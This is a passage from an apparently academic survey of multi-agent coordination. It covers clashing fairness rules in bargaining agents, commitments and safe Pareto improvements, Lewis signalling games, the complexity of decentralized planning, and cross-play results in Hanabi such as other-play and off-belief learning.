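Stastny and colleagues examined what happens when separate designers build such rules into learning agents. Their simplest game is an asymmetric version of Luce and Raiffa's game about a couple choosing an evening out. If both players choose B, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing.

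The utilitarian rule selects B, where the total is 5 instead of 4. The egalitarian rule selects S, where the worse-off player gets 2 instead of 1. The Nash rule selects a coin toss that both players can see, since the average payoffs of 3 and 1.5 have a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either option alone. The rules disagree because the payoffs are lopsided. If the payoffs were symmetric, say 3 and 2 for one option and 2 and 3 for the other, every impartial rule would select the coin toss.

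One of the two methods the researchers used to train agents has no explicit fairness rule, but each agent takes into account how its behaviour will affect what its partner learns. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents from separate runs all cooperated. In the repeated game above, each run settled on a good outcome, but the outcome varied between runs, and agents from runs with different outcomes failed when paired. Training runs can therefore produce incompatible agents even if no designer has chosen a fairness rule.

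With the other method, an agent learns a cooperative strategy that maximises a chosen measure of welfare, and it punishes a partner who departs from that strategy. The researchers tried this in a game where two agents move around a grid collecting coins. The agents must collect some coins together, and these benefit one agent more than the other. Each agent can also collect coins of its own colour by itself. One welfare measure was the total payoff, and the other was the total payoff minus a penalty for inequality. Under the second measure, the worse-off agent may sometimes take a coin alone.

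The scores below range from 0, for a complete failure to cooperate, to 1, for an outcome that is ideal by at least one of the two measures. The last row and column are for agents that accept either measure.

| First agent's measure | Second agent: total payoff | Second agent: total minus inequality | Second agent: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total payoff | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Total minus inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
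| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Agents with different measures scored 0.12 in one arrangement but 0.92 when they swapped measures. Stastny and colleagues observed that agents sometimes treated a partner's attempt at fairness as cheating and punished it, which probably explains the difference. If the worse-off agent takes a coin that it counts as fair compensation, a partner interested only in the total will punish it. With the measures swapped, the worse-off agent never takes that coin, although the better-off agent would tolerate it. Similarly, in the demand game, rival fairness rules clash only when each player's rule gives that player more than the other's rule allows.

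As in the lever game, equilibrium play puts an upper bound on payoffs instead of a lower bound. When two agents follow different equilibria, neither can get more than it would have got by playing its part in the partner's equilibrium, and either can get much less. Stastny and colleagues prove that in some repeated games, two agents that each punish departures from the equilibrium it considers fair end up punishing each other forever.

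These experiments gave each agent full knowledge of the other's payoffs, so ignorance of what the partner wanted did not cause the failures. They were also small and used hand-picked welfare measures. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) later compared people, language models and Bayesian agents, which calculate with explicit probabilities, in the same trading game. The Bayesian agents bargained hard and often rejected offers, people made concessions out of fairness, and the language models accepted most offers. Total gains could still look similar. But these players differ in much more than their ideas of fairness, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of conflicting fairness rules.

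*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) used a task closer to the demand game. Without talking, two players each choose which of them should get each of several disks. If they agree on a disk, its new owner gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of that value. Every division they agree on is an equilibrium. When the researchers matched the model GPT-oss-120B against recorded human choices, it did about as well as a cooperative player. That is better than the worst results with trained agents, but the penalty for disagreeing here is only 20% of a disk's value.

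### Agreeing on a rule beforehand

If all designers adopt the same rule, their agents' principles don't conflict. In the coin game, pairs that shared a measure scored 0.82 and 0.95. But the designers may prefer different rules. In the demand game, player 1's designer prefers the Nash rule and player 2's prefers the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, so choosing a rule partly decides how the money is divided.

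They must also agree on the utilities that go into the rule. If player 2 claims that their utility is proportional to the money they receive, rather than to its square root, both Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's give an equal split. Player 2 gets 0.5 by lying, whereas telling the truth gets them 0.333 under Nash's rule and 0.382 under Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

Agents might also arrive at the same principle without their designers agreeing on one. In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026), groups of AI agents and groups of people discussed principles for distributing income. Both kinds of group chose the same principle most often, with 29 of 33 AI groups and 23 of 34 human groups choosing it. This is encouraging, but two agents that endorse the same principle could still disagree about what it implies for a particular pair of players.

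### Accepting more than one rule

Stastny and colleagues also built agents that each accept a list of fairness rules. An agent starts with one rule and switches to another on its list if its partner seems to follow a different one. It punishes only behaviour that none of its rules can explain. In the coin game, the pair that had scored 0.12 scored 0.69 when the second agent accepted both measures and 0.91 when the first did. In the simpler game, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no rule in common.

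But an agent that accepts both rules ends up following whichever one a stubborn partner insists on. Suppose the first player's preferred rule leads to B in the lopsided game and the second player's leads to S. If two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on either option, and the rounds they lose while searching don't matter, their designers face this choice:

| | Second agent insists | Second agent accepts either |
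|---|---|---|
| First agent insists | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| First agent accepts either | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Each designer prefers an agent that insists if the other's agent is flexible, and a flexible agent if the other's insists. Both outcomes in which exactly one agent insists are equilibria, and they are incompatible. Flexibility is still a sensible precaution because it avoids a payoff of zero, but the designers now have to coordinate on whose agent will be flexible.

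### Making binding commitments

If a hunter could make a binding promise to hunt stag if and only if the partner does, that hunter would never hunt stag alone. If both hunters make this promise, they can keep it by hunting stag together or hare together, and both prefer stag. Gudmundsson and Hougaard study such promises, which players could enforce with *smart contracts*, programs on a shared ledger that nobody can change once they are running. In the effort game, each player would put down a deposit and promise to match the lowest effort among the others. The contract could then start everyone at an effort of 7 and lower the efforts only if somebody had committed to less.

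This removes most of the risk from the stag hunt and the effort game, if the players trust the contract and it carries out the best outcome consistent with their promises. It does not settle how to divide a sum. If each player promises to demand exactly what the other leaves, every split of the whole sum fulfils both promises, and the players rank these splits in opposite orders. Gudmundsson and Hougaard find the same ambiguity in the couple's choice between two evenings out.

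Repetition may help players divide a sum. In *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, Pei (2025) studies players who divide a new surplus each period and lose it if they commit to incompatible demands. When neither player is committed, they repeat the last division that worked. If the players are patient and the penalty for committing is small, there are equilibria in which they make fair demands in almost every period. This result does not show that two strangers will reach such an equilibrium.

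Even an enforceable deal can fail if the players disagree about what would happen without it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate this with Chicken, in which two players each dare or swerve. If one dares and the other swerves, the one who dares gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3, and if both dare, each loses 9. They could agree to toss a coin for who dares, which averages 3 each. But if each expects the other to swerve without a deal, each expects to get 5 by daring and will refuse the coin toss.

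A *safe Pareto improvement* is an agreement that leaves every player at least as well off, however they would have played. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example, player 2 also has an option to concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never choose it, since swerving always pays more. The players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper, and then to act and make payments so that each payoff $v$ in the original game becomes $0.5v + 2.5$:

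| Slips | Original payoffs | New payoffs | How the players produce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 4 |
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |

If the players had reduced only the harm from a crash, daring would have become more attractive. Because they instead rescale every payoff in the same way, daring is still better only when the other player swerves with probability above 5/6, as in the original game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore assume that the players will write on the slips whatever they would otherwise have done. If so, neither loses by signing, even if each is certain that the other would have swerved.

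In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's tests on randomly generated games, such improvements were available much more often when the players could pay each other. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) applies a related idea to programs that bargain on people's behalf and can renegotiate when their first demands would lead to a poor outcome. In the Chicken example, the agreement makes a clash less harmful but no less likely, and two players who both write "dare" still lose 2 each.

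## A two-signal code and the effect of hidden information

If the players in the ten-lever game took turns in plain view, they would never fail, because the second would pull the same lever as the first. But seeing a partner's move is not enough when the partner knows something the player doesn't. A game that the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969 isolates this difficulty.

A *sender* sees which of two equally likely states the world is in, say rain or sun, and raises either a red flag or a blue one. A *receiver*, who sees the flag but not the weather, then prepares for rain or for sun. Both get 1 if the receiver prepares for the actual weather and 0 otherwise. The flags cost nothing and have no meaning of their own. Each player has four pure strategies, and the table shows the average payoff that both receive:

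| | Reads red as rain, blue as sun | Reads red as sun, blue as rain | Always prepares for rain | Always prepares for sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red for rain, blue for sun | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red for sun, blue for rain | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always red | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always blue | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

There are two perfect codes, red-for-rain and red-for-sun. Each earns 1 when both players use it, but a sender with one code and a receiver with the other always fail. The sender can guarantee 0.5, the security level, by ignoring the weather, and the receiver can guarantee it by ignoring the flag. Swapping the colours leaves the game unchanged, so both codes have an other-play score of 0.5. Other-play therefore doesn't favour either code over ignoring the flags.

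With $n$ equally likely states, $n$ signals and $n$ acts, there are $n!$ perfect codes, which means 6 for three states and 3,628,800 for ten. Two different codes may still agree about some signals. Whatever the state, the sender shows some signal, and a receiver who has picked a code at random is equally likely to read that signal as any of the $n$ states. The two therefore succeed $1/n$ of the time on average. With three states, for example, they have the same code 1/6 of the time, agree about exactly one signal half the time and agree about none 1/3 of the time, which gives

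$$\tfrac{1}{6}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0) = \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

A receiver who ignores the signals is also right $1/n$ of the time. So strangers who pick codes at random do no better, on average, than players who don't communicate.

They could agree on a code beforehand if they already shared a language, but then we would have to explain how they came to share that language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) cites Bertrand Russell's joke about a parliament of speechless elders meeting to agree on a word for cows. Lewis developed a theory in response to this puzzle, explaining how conventions can exist without any agreement, even a tacit one.

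### What a signal means

When the receiver sees a red flag, Bayes' rule gives the probability of rain:

$$P(\text{rain} \mid \text{red}) = \frac{P(\text{red} \mid \text{rain})\,P(\text{rain})}{P(\text{red} \mid \text{rain})\,P(\text{rain}) + P(\text{red} \mid \text{sun})\,P(\text{sun})}.$$

The rules of the game set $P(\text{rain})$ and $P(\text{sun})$ at 1/2 each. The other two probabilities are the sender's strategy, which the rules don't specify.

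Suppose it is raining and the sender raises the red flag. A sender with the red-for-rain code would do this, and so would one who always raises red. The receiver should be certain of rain if the sender is using the code, but should still put the chance of rain at 1/2 if the sender always raises red. The two senders differ only in what they would have done in sunshine. Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call such choices counterfactual actions. In their method, what players conclude from a partner's move depends on the moves the partner would have made with other cards.

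If a receiver is 70% sure that red means rain and otherwise expects it to mean sun, then on seeing a red flag the receiver will be 70% sure of rain. A receiver who thinks the two codes are equally likely learns nothing from the flag, even though they are certain that the sender is using it to report the weather.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues make the point more generally in *Off-Belief Learning* (2021). When players can see the whole state of a game, the value of a position depends only on how they will play from there. When a player sees only part of the state, the value also depends on how the partner has played so far, because that determines which hidden states are likely. A player who is wrong about the partner's past strategy can therefore choose badly even if both agree on how to play from now on.

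Their remedy is to interpret the partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random, while expecting sensible play in future. The player then relies only on *grounded* information, which is true whatever the partner's strategy. Lewis's flags provide no such information, so a receiver who reasons this way averages 0.5. Suppose the sender can also open a window to let the receiver see the weather, which lowers each player's payoff by 0.2. Two players who reason this way will use the window and get 0.8 every time, even if they have never met. Like choosing the 0.9 lever, using the window yields less than the best payoff but doesn't require an arbitrary choice. This result depends on expecting sensible play in future, because a sender who expected the receiver to act at random after looking through the window would have no reason to open it.

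### Learning a code by watching

If the receiver knows that the sender uses one of the two perfect codes, and sees the weather after each round, they can work out which code it is from a single round. For example, a red flag on a rainy day shows that red means rain.

Larger codes take longer to learn because each round shows only what the sender does in one state. With ten equally likely states, a receiver needs about 19 rounds on average to see nine of them, and can then infer the tenth by elimination. In a long game, a strategy has to cover every sequence of observations a player might have made. After 20 yes-or-no observations there are more than a million possible sequences, and only one occurs in each play of the game.

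The players also have to notice the mismatch. Two drivers who choose different sides of the road find out immediately. If team members see only part of the game and learn only their final score, they may not be able to tell a misread signal from bad luck. Even when they do notice, the sender and the receiver may both switch codes and mismatch again, like two players who both switch levers in the two-lever game.

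People overcome these difficulties in simple cases. In *David Lewis in the lab*, Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues (2018) found that small groups playing Lewis's game in experiments can quickly develop shared meanings for the signals. These players could learn from one another over repeated rounds, which two programs that meet only once cannot do.

### Changing one signal at a time

Suppose the two players share the red-for-rain code, and the sender tries raising blue instead of red when it rains. The sender now raises blue in all weather, so the receiver can't learn anything from it. If the receiver keeps reading blue as sun, the players fail whenever it rains. If the receiver starts reading it as rain, they fail whenever it is sunny, even though the sender's behavior on sunny days hasn't changed. Changing what the sender does in one state has changed the meaning of a signal used in another.

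Bard and colleagues see the same interdependence in Hanabi, where a partner's response to a hint depends on which other situations call for that hint. They warn that learning programs can misjudge the effect of a change when they experiment with one action at a time. A player can even learn something from not getting a hint, since it suggests that the player isn't in a situation where the partner would have given one.

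This makes poor codes hard to escape. Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, gives an example with three states, which we can call rain, sun and snow:

| State | Flag | Receiver prepares for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Red | Rain | 1 |
| Sun | Blue | Snow | 0 |
| Snow | Blue | Snow | 1 |

There is also a green flag, which the sender never uses and the receiver would read as snow. If the states are equally likely, the players average 2/3. They could get 1 every time if the sender raised green for sun and the receiver read green as sun. But if only the sender changes, the receiver still prepares for snow, and changing only the receiver has no effect because the sender never raises the green flag. A program that tested these two changes separately would find no benefit in either.

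The program could test changes in combination, but that takes a lot of computation. *Joint Policy Search for Multi-agent Collaboration with Imperfect Information* (2020) points out that a change at one decision point also alters how often the players reach later ones, so a naive test has to evaluate the whole game again. Its method splits the total effect into a sum over situations, in which every situation where the players' choices stay the same contributes zero, so the program has to examine only the situations where choices changed. The researchers applied this to bidding in bridge, where partners use their bids to describe hidden cards.

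Exploring with random actions also makes signals less informative, a problem that *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Foerster, 2019) analyses with Bayes' rule. Suppose it rains on 10 days in 100, and a sender who uses red for rain explores by picking a flag at random 20% of the time. On average, the sender raises red on 9 of the 10 rainy days and 9 of the 90 sunny ones. A red flag therefore means only a 50% chance of rain, and the receiver gains nothing by acting on it. Hu and Foerster's solution is to let the receiver also see, during training, which flag the sender would have raised without the random choice. The receiver no longer needs this information after training, because the random choices stop.

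Foerster and colleagues instead have the program experiment with complete rules. They imagine a coordinator who sees only what every player can see and announces a rule such as "red for rain, blue for sun", which the sender applies to the actual weather. The coordinator can replace one code with another in a single step. Since there is no real coordinator, each player works out the announcement alone, using random numbers they all shared before the game.

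Both methods help a team that trains together find a good code, but they give two separately trained teams no reason to find the same one.

### When nobody signals or listens

If the sender always raises red and the receiver always prepares for rain, neither can gain by changing alone. Reporting the weather wouldn't help because the receiver ignores the flag, and watching the flag wouldn't help because it never changes. Game theorists call this a *babbling equilibrium*, or a pooling equilibrium. In the two-flag game, its payoff is 0.5, the security level.

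Skyrms describes populations of senders and receivers in which strategies that earn more become more common. Babbling is unstable in these populations when the two states are equally likely. Suppose most senders always raise the same flag but a few adopt the red-for-rain code. A receiver who reads red as rain is always right with those few and right half the time with everyone else, so reading the flags earns more than ignoring them, however rare the informative senders are. More receivers then read the flags, which gives more senders a reason to use the code. Almost every starting mix of strategies ends in one of the two perfect codes.

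If it rains on only 10% of days, however, a receiver who ignores the flags and always prepares for sun is right 90% of the time. Suppose the uninformative senders are evenly split between always red and always blue. A receiver who follows the code is right half the time with these senders, so following it beats ignoring the flags only if more than 80% of all senders use the code. Below that level, receivers do better to ignore the flags, and senders then have no reason to adopt a code. Skyrms reports that a sizeable share of starting populations can end up babbling when the states are unequally likely. Populations can similarly end up with the flawed three-state code above, even when the states are equally likely. Occasional random changes of strategy sometimes help a population escape.

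Costs can make babbling more stable still. In another of Skyrms's examples, one state has a probability of 1/3, one signal costs the sender 0.3, and paying attention costs the receiver 0.1. Let the rarer state be rain and the expensive flag red. If they use the red-for-rain code, each averages 0.9. If the sender always raises blue and the receiver always prepares for sun, each averages 0.67, and a player who departs from this alone does strictly worse. They are in much the same position as two hunters who both hunt hare. (Strictly, this is now a mixed-motive game, since the players pay different costs.)

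The flag that lowers the sender's payoff has one benefit for strangers who want to communicate, because it gives them a reason to choose red-for-rain without a prior agreement. Using that flag for the rarer state lowers the sender's payoff by 0.1 on average, compared with 0.2 for the opposite code.

### Hidden cards in a zero-sum game

If the sender and receiver are instead opponents, the receiver gets 1 for preparing correctly and the sender loses 1. The sender can hold the receiver to 0.5 by always raising the same flag, and the receiver can secure 0.5 by always preparing for rain. Babbling therefore secures the value of the game for both opponents, although it gives two partners only half of what they could earn together.

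Poker players, however, usually reveal something about their cards when they bet, and an opponent can apply Bayes' rule to a bet just as a receiver does to a flag. In a small version of poker, two players each put 1 into the pot. The *bettor* draws a card that only the bettor sees and that is equally likely to be high or low. The bettor either folds, losing 1, or bets another 1. After a bet, the *caller* either folds, losing 1, or calls by adding another 1. After a call, the bettor wins 2 with a high card and loses 2 with a low one.

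The bettor should always bet with a high card. Betting with a low card is a bluff, and the meaning of a bet depends on how often the bettor bluffs. The last three columns show the bettor's average winnings, which are the caller's average losses:

| Bettor bluffs with a low card | Chance that a bet means a high card | Caller always folds | Caller calls 2/3 of the time | Caller always calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
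| Never | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1/3 of the time | 3/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Always | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |

A caller who believes the bettor never bluffs always folds, and loses 1 per hand if the bettor in fact always bluffs. A caller who calls 2/3 of the time loses 1/3 per hand on average in every row. Against this caller, a bluff wins 1 with probability 1/3 and loses 2 with probability 2/3, for an average of −1, the same as if the bettor folded. The bettor can't gain by bluffing more or less often, and the caller doesn't need to know what a bet means.

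This guarantee applies to the hand as a whole, before anyone sees a card. If the bettor never bluffs, then after a bet the caller loses 5/3 on average by calling 2/3 of the time, but would lose only 1 by always folding. The caller makes up for this loss in the hands where the bettor draws a low card and folds. So the value of the caller's position after a bet depends on the bettor's strategy, just as the meaning of a flag depends on the sender's. But the lower limit on the caller's average result over all hands is the same whatever the bettor does.

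Equilibria also remain interchangeable when cards are hidden, because the proof, like the proof of the guarantee, compares only complete strategies. Lewis's receiver can also secure a guarantee without knowing the partner's strategy, but only by giving up the chance of earning 1.

### Incompatible strategies and strategies that are hard to find

Lewis's two-flag game, like the lever game, is trivial to solve. In larger games, hidden information can also make good joint strategies hard to find, even for a single planner who writes every player's strategy. This difficulty is separate from the problem of incompatible strategies, which a single planner avoids. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, observes that a common-interest game can be treated as one planner's choice among joint actions. This gives the correct best payoff but doesn't specify which of several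 equally good joint actions each player will aim for.

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, measured the planner's difficulty. They asked how hard it is to determine whether any joint strategy can reach a given total reward within a limited number of steps:

| Who acts, and what they see | Complexity |
|---|---|
| One agent that sees the whole state | P-complete |
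| One agent that sees part of the state | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more agents that each make their own partial observations | NEXP-complete |

"Complete" means that a problem is among the hardest in its class. A computer can solve problems in P in polynomial time, which means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem's description. Problems in PSPACE need only a polynomial amount of memory, but they may take much more time. For problems in NEXP, even checking a proposed solution may take exponential time. Mathematicians have proved that P and NEXP are different, so no algorithm can solve every problem in the last row in polynomial time. Bernstein and colleagues expect the worst cases to take doubly exponential time.

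Their proof uses a tiling puzzle, in which the task is to fill a square grid with tiles from a given set so that all neighbouring tiles are compatible. In the game, chance picks two squares of the grid and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its own square without seeing the other's. The agents are penalised if they name different tiles for the same square or incompatible tiles for neighbouring squares. They can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if the grid has a valid tiling, because each agent's answer has to fit every square the other might have seen. Forty coin flips are enough to pick two squares from a grid of 1,024 by 1,024, so a short game can contain a puzzle with more than a million squares.

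If the grid has several valid tilings, agents from two different planners can also be incompatible. Each planner might find a perfect solution, but if the solutions differ at some square, the two agents will name different tiles there. A faster computer would help each planner find a tiling sooner, but it wouldn't make them find the same one.

The NEXP result describes the worst case. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) identify easier classes of problem, including some solvable in polynomial time. They also find that letting the agents communicate doesn't change the worst-case complexity of any class they study, although it can improve their performance.

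Comparing the NEXP result directly with the efficient methods for zero-sum games would be misleading, because they use different measures of problem size. Bernstein and colleagues measure the size of a compact description of the rules, whereas results for zero-sum games usually measure the size of the *game tree*, which lists every possible course of play and can be exponentially larger.

von Stengel (1996), in *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies*, works with trees. He describes a player's strategy by the probabilities of that player's possible sequences of moves, instead of listing every complete plan. A linear program whose size is proportional to the tree then solves any two-player zero-sum game, including one with hidden cards, if the players have *perfect recall*, meaning that they never forget what they have seen or done.

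*On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games with Common Payoffs* (Chu and Halpern, 2018) proves that common-interest games are much harder by this measure. Determining whether two players can average at least a given payoff is NP-complete, even if each player moves only once after a single chance event. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem, and most researchers believe none exists. Chu and Halpern add that essentially the same proof covers getting within a fixed fraction of the best payoff.

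The game is based on a logic puzzle made of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", where the task is to choose truth values for the letters so that every clause holds. Chance picks a clause and one of its three statements. Player 1 sees only the letter in that statement and says "true" or "false". Player 2 sees only the clause and picks one of its statements. Both get 3 if player 2 picks the same statement as chance and player 1's answer makes it true, and nothing otherwise. Player 2 matches chance a third of the time, so the players can average at most 1. Player 1 can't tell which clause a letter came from and so has to give the same answer for that letter in every clause, which means the players can reach 1 only if the puzzle has a solution.

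This difficulty disappears if both players see what chance has picked, because a program can then find their best joint strategy in linear time. Reading through a payoff matrix is also simple and was enough for the lever game, but here the matrix may be enormous. If each player can make any of 20 observations and then has two actions, the game tree has about 2,800 nodes, while the matrix has more than a trillion cells.

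The zero-sum problem is easier because the planner needs only the strategy with the best worst case for one player, which a linear program can find. In a common-interest game, the planner has to choose both strategies together, and the payoff depends on products of the two players' probabilities. Improving one strategy at a time is easy, but it can stop at an inferior equilibrium such as babbling.

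Besides shared payoffs, hidden information within a team can cause this difficulty. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) considers zero-sum games between two teams whose members can't pool what they know. Such a team is equivalent to a single player who forgets things, since each member acts without information that another member has. Finding an equilibrium in these games is also NP-hard, even though the two sides are completely opposed. The linear program's speed therefore depends on both the payoffs adding up to zero and each side being a single player with perfect recall.

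## Hanabi and partners trained apart

Hanabi players can see everyone's hand except their own, so they depend on their teammates for information, as Lewis's receiver does. But they can signal only through moves that also affect the score. Together they build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, and each stack must run in order from 1 to 5. The deck has 50 cards, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5.

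On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. A hint identifies all the cards of one colour or one rank in a teammate's hand. Each hint uses one of the team's eight hint tokens, and the team gets a token back by discarding a card or finishing a stack. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that doesn't fit.

The team gets one point for each card on the stacks, so a perfect score is 25. Under the published rules, a team that loses its third life scores 0. Many researchers instead let the team keep the points it had. Average scores under the two rules are not comparable, especially for teams that often lose all three lives.

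### Why players have to read intentions

Bard and colleagues calculated that a team of two can give at most 29 hints in a game with a perfect score. Such a game puts 25 of the 50 cards on the stacks and leaves 25 spare. The players still hold ten cards when the deck runs out, and each player can use only one more, so at least eight of the spare cards are never discarded for a hint token. The team therefore gets at most 17 tokens from discards, plus the eight it starts with and four from finished stacks (the fifth ends the game). Identifying a card completely usually takes one hint for colour and another for rank. One hint can mark several cards, but Bard and colleagues conclude that there are still too few hints to identify all 25 cards that must be played.

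Hanabi players have to work out why a teammate gave a hint. Even beginners will play a card after learning only its colour, because a teammate would have had little reason to point it out if it weren't playable.

Experienced players use a more elaborate inference called the *finesse*. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo take turns in that order, and the only 2 that fits on a stack is the white one. Cleo holds the red 2. Ben holds the red 1, which would start the red stack, but he doesn't know it. Ana tells Cleo which of her cards is a 2. Cleo will probably take it for the white 2 and play it. Ben can see that it is the red 2 and that the team would lose a life. He assumes Ana wouldn't set Cleo up for a mistake, so he concludes that he must have the red 1 and should play it first. By convention it is his newest card, so he plays that one, and Cleo's red 2 then fits. Ana's hint gets two cards onto the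 stacks for one token. If Ben doesn't know the tactic, Cleo plays the red 2 too early and the team loses a life.

Programs can use codes that have even less to do with the literal hint. HatBot, a hand-written program for five players, recommends that each teammate play or discard one of four cards, which makes eight possible recommendations. It numbers them, adds up the numbers for its four teammates, divides by eight and uses the remainder to choose one of eight kinds of hint. If the recommendations are 3, 5, 1 and 6, the sum is 15 and the remainder is 7. The teammate whose recommendation is 5 can see the other three hands and work out 3, 1 and 6. Subtracting their sum from 7 gives −3, and adding 8 gives 5. The other teammates do the same, so all four learn what to do from one hint. WTFWThat, a program with a related code, averaged 24.89 points with five players. A newcomer who took its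 hints literally would miss nearly all of this information.

### The first tests with unfamiliar teammates

Bard and colleagues also tested programs that learned their own conventions. For two-player games, they took the ten best agents from 50 separate runs of a learning method called ACHA and the best agent from another method, Rainbow. Each pairing played 1,000 games, with lost games counted as 0. Every agent scored at least 20 when paired with a copy of itself, but most scored only slightly more than zero when paired with a different agent. The same thing happened in four-player games when one agent joined three copies of another.

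The ACHA agents had learned different codes. One used colour hints to tell its partner to discard the fourth card, while another used different colours to indicate which card to play. Bard and colleagues also paired ACHA agents with SmartBot, a hand-written program that assumes its partner follows the same rules. SmartBot crashed because the ACHA agents made moves that its rules excluded. After simple fixes, the pairs scored 0.

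The Rainbow agents were an exception, since separate runs learned nearly identical strategies. They mostly gave rank hints, typically to show that the partner's newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues suspect that this was partly because Rainbow could remember only the previous move, which allowed fewer conventions. Its best two-player agent averaged 20.64 in self-play, compared with 22.73 for ACHA. Rainbow also had far less training, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of the simpler strategy.

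### Other-play with twelve agents per method

In 2020, Hu and colleagues tested other-play in two-player Hanabi. Other-play trains an agent to do well with randomly relabelled versions of its partner, and here the relabellings were the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours. The baseline was the Simplified Action Decoder, a self-play method in which, during training, an agent sees both its partner's actual move and the move the partner would have made without exploring. Some agents were also trained on an *auxiliary task*, predicting whether each of their own cards was playable, safe to discard, or not known to be either.

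For each method, the researchers trained 12 agents, using four network designs with three random starting points each. They then had every pairing play 10,000 games.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| Baseline with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| Baseline with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
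| Baseline with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

These averages probably count lost games as 0, because the 2021 paper on off-belief learning uses that rule and reports the same average of 2.52 for the same baseline agents.

The self-play scores are almost identical, so the failures in cross-play can't be predicted from them. Other-play raised the cross-play score by nearly 13 points, but the auxiliary task alone raised it by 15. Hu and colleagues think this task encourages agents to act on what they actually know about their cards.

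Two good agents can do badly together if they read the same hint differently. In one case, a baseline agent hinted a particular colour to tell its partner to discard the first card. The partner, from another training run, took the hint as an instruction to play the second card. Each reading worked with the agent's own training partner, but together the agents would play unsuitable cards and lose lives.

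Other-play removes codes of this kind by shuffling the colours separately for each player in training. A particular colour can't have a private meaning if the partner may see it as any of the five. But the shuffling doesn't affect a rule such as "any colour hint means play the fifth card". One of the other-play agents had learned this rule, and it was the worst partner for the best agent in its group. The two-lever game has the same problem, since relabelling the levers doesn't affect either "repeat" or "switch".

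The agents with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly after training with other-play, while those with more complex networks developed a wider range of strategies and cooperated less well. As with Rainbow, less capable learners may have been more compatible because they had fewer conventions available.

Hu and colleagues then tested two agents with 20 people from a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each person played one game with the best agent trained with both other-play and the auxiliary task, and one with a leading self-play agent. The players knew nothing about how either agent worked. Two people played each deck, one with each agent.

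People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three. Teams kept their points when they lost all their lives, which happened in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. If those games had counted as 0, the other-play agent could have averaged at most 13.75 and the self-play agent at most 3.75, since only three of its 20 games would have scored any points.

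This is encouraging, but the test included only one agent of each kind. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting points. A high score with agents trained by the same method was therefore not enough for it to play well with people.

### Off-belief learning, step by step

Off-belief learning (Hu et al., 2021) relies only on grounded information, like the window in the weather game. Under this method, a green hint in Hanabi shows only that a card is green, not that the partner thinks the card is playable. The method starts with a fixed policy $\pi_0$, usually one that moves at random, and trains a new policy $\pi_1$ on the assumption that $\pi_0$ made all past moves and that everyone will use $\pi_1$ from then on.

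The training works as follows:

1. The random policy plays many games. A neural network, called the *belief model*, learns to estimate what a player might be holding from everything that player has seen.
2. The new policy plays a game and chooses an action.
3. The training program draws an imaginary hand from the belief model and tries the action in a copy of the game with that hand. The partner answers with the new policy.
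4. The program uses the points from these imaginary turns, plus an estimate of the points still to come, to judge the action. The real game then continues.

If $\tau$ is everything a player has seen and $B_0(\tau)$ gives the probabilities of the possible hidden cards under $\pi_0$, the value of an action $a$ is

$$Q(a \mid \tau) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim B_0(\tau)}\big[\,R(a, \pi_1, h)\,\big],$$

where $R(a, \pi_1, h)$ is the number of further points the team can expect if the hidden cards are $h$, the player chooses $a$ now and everyone follows $\pi_1$ afterwards.

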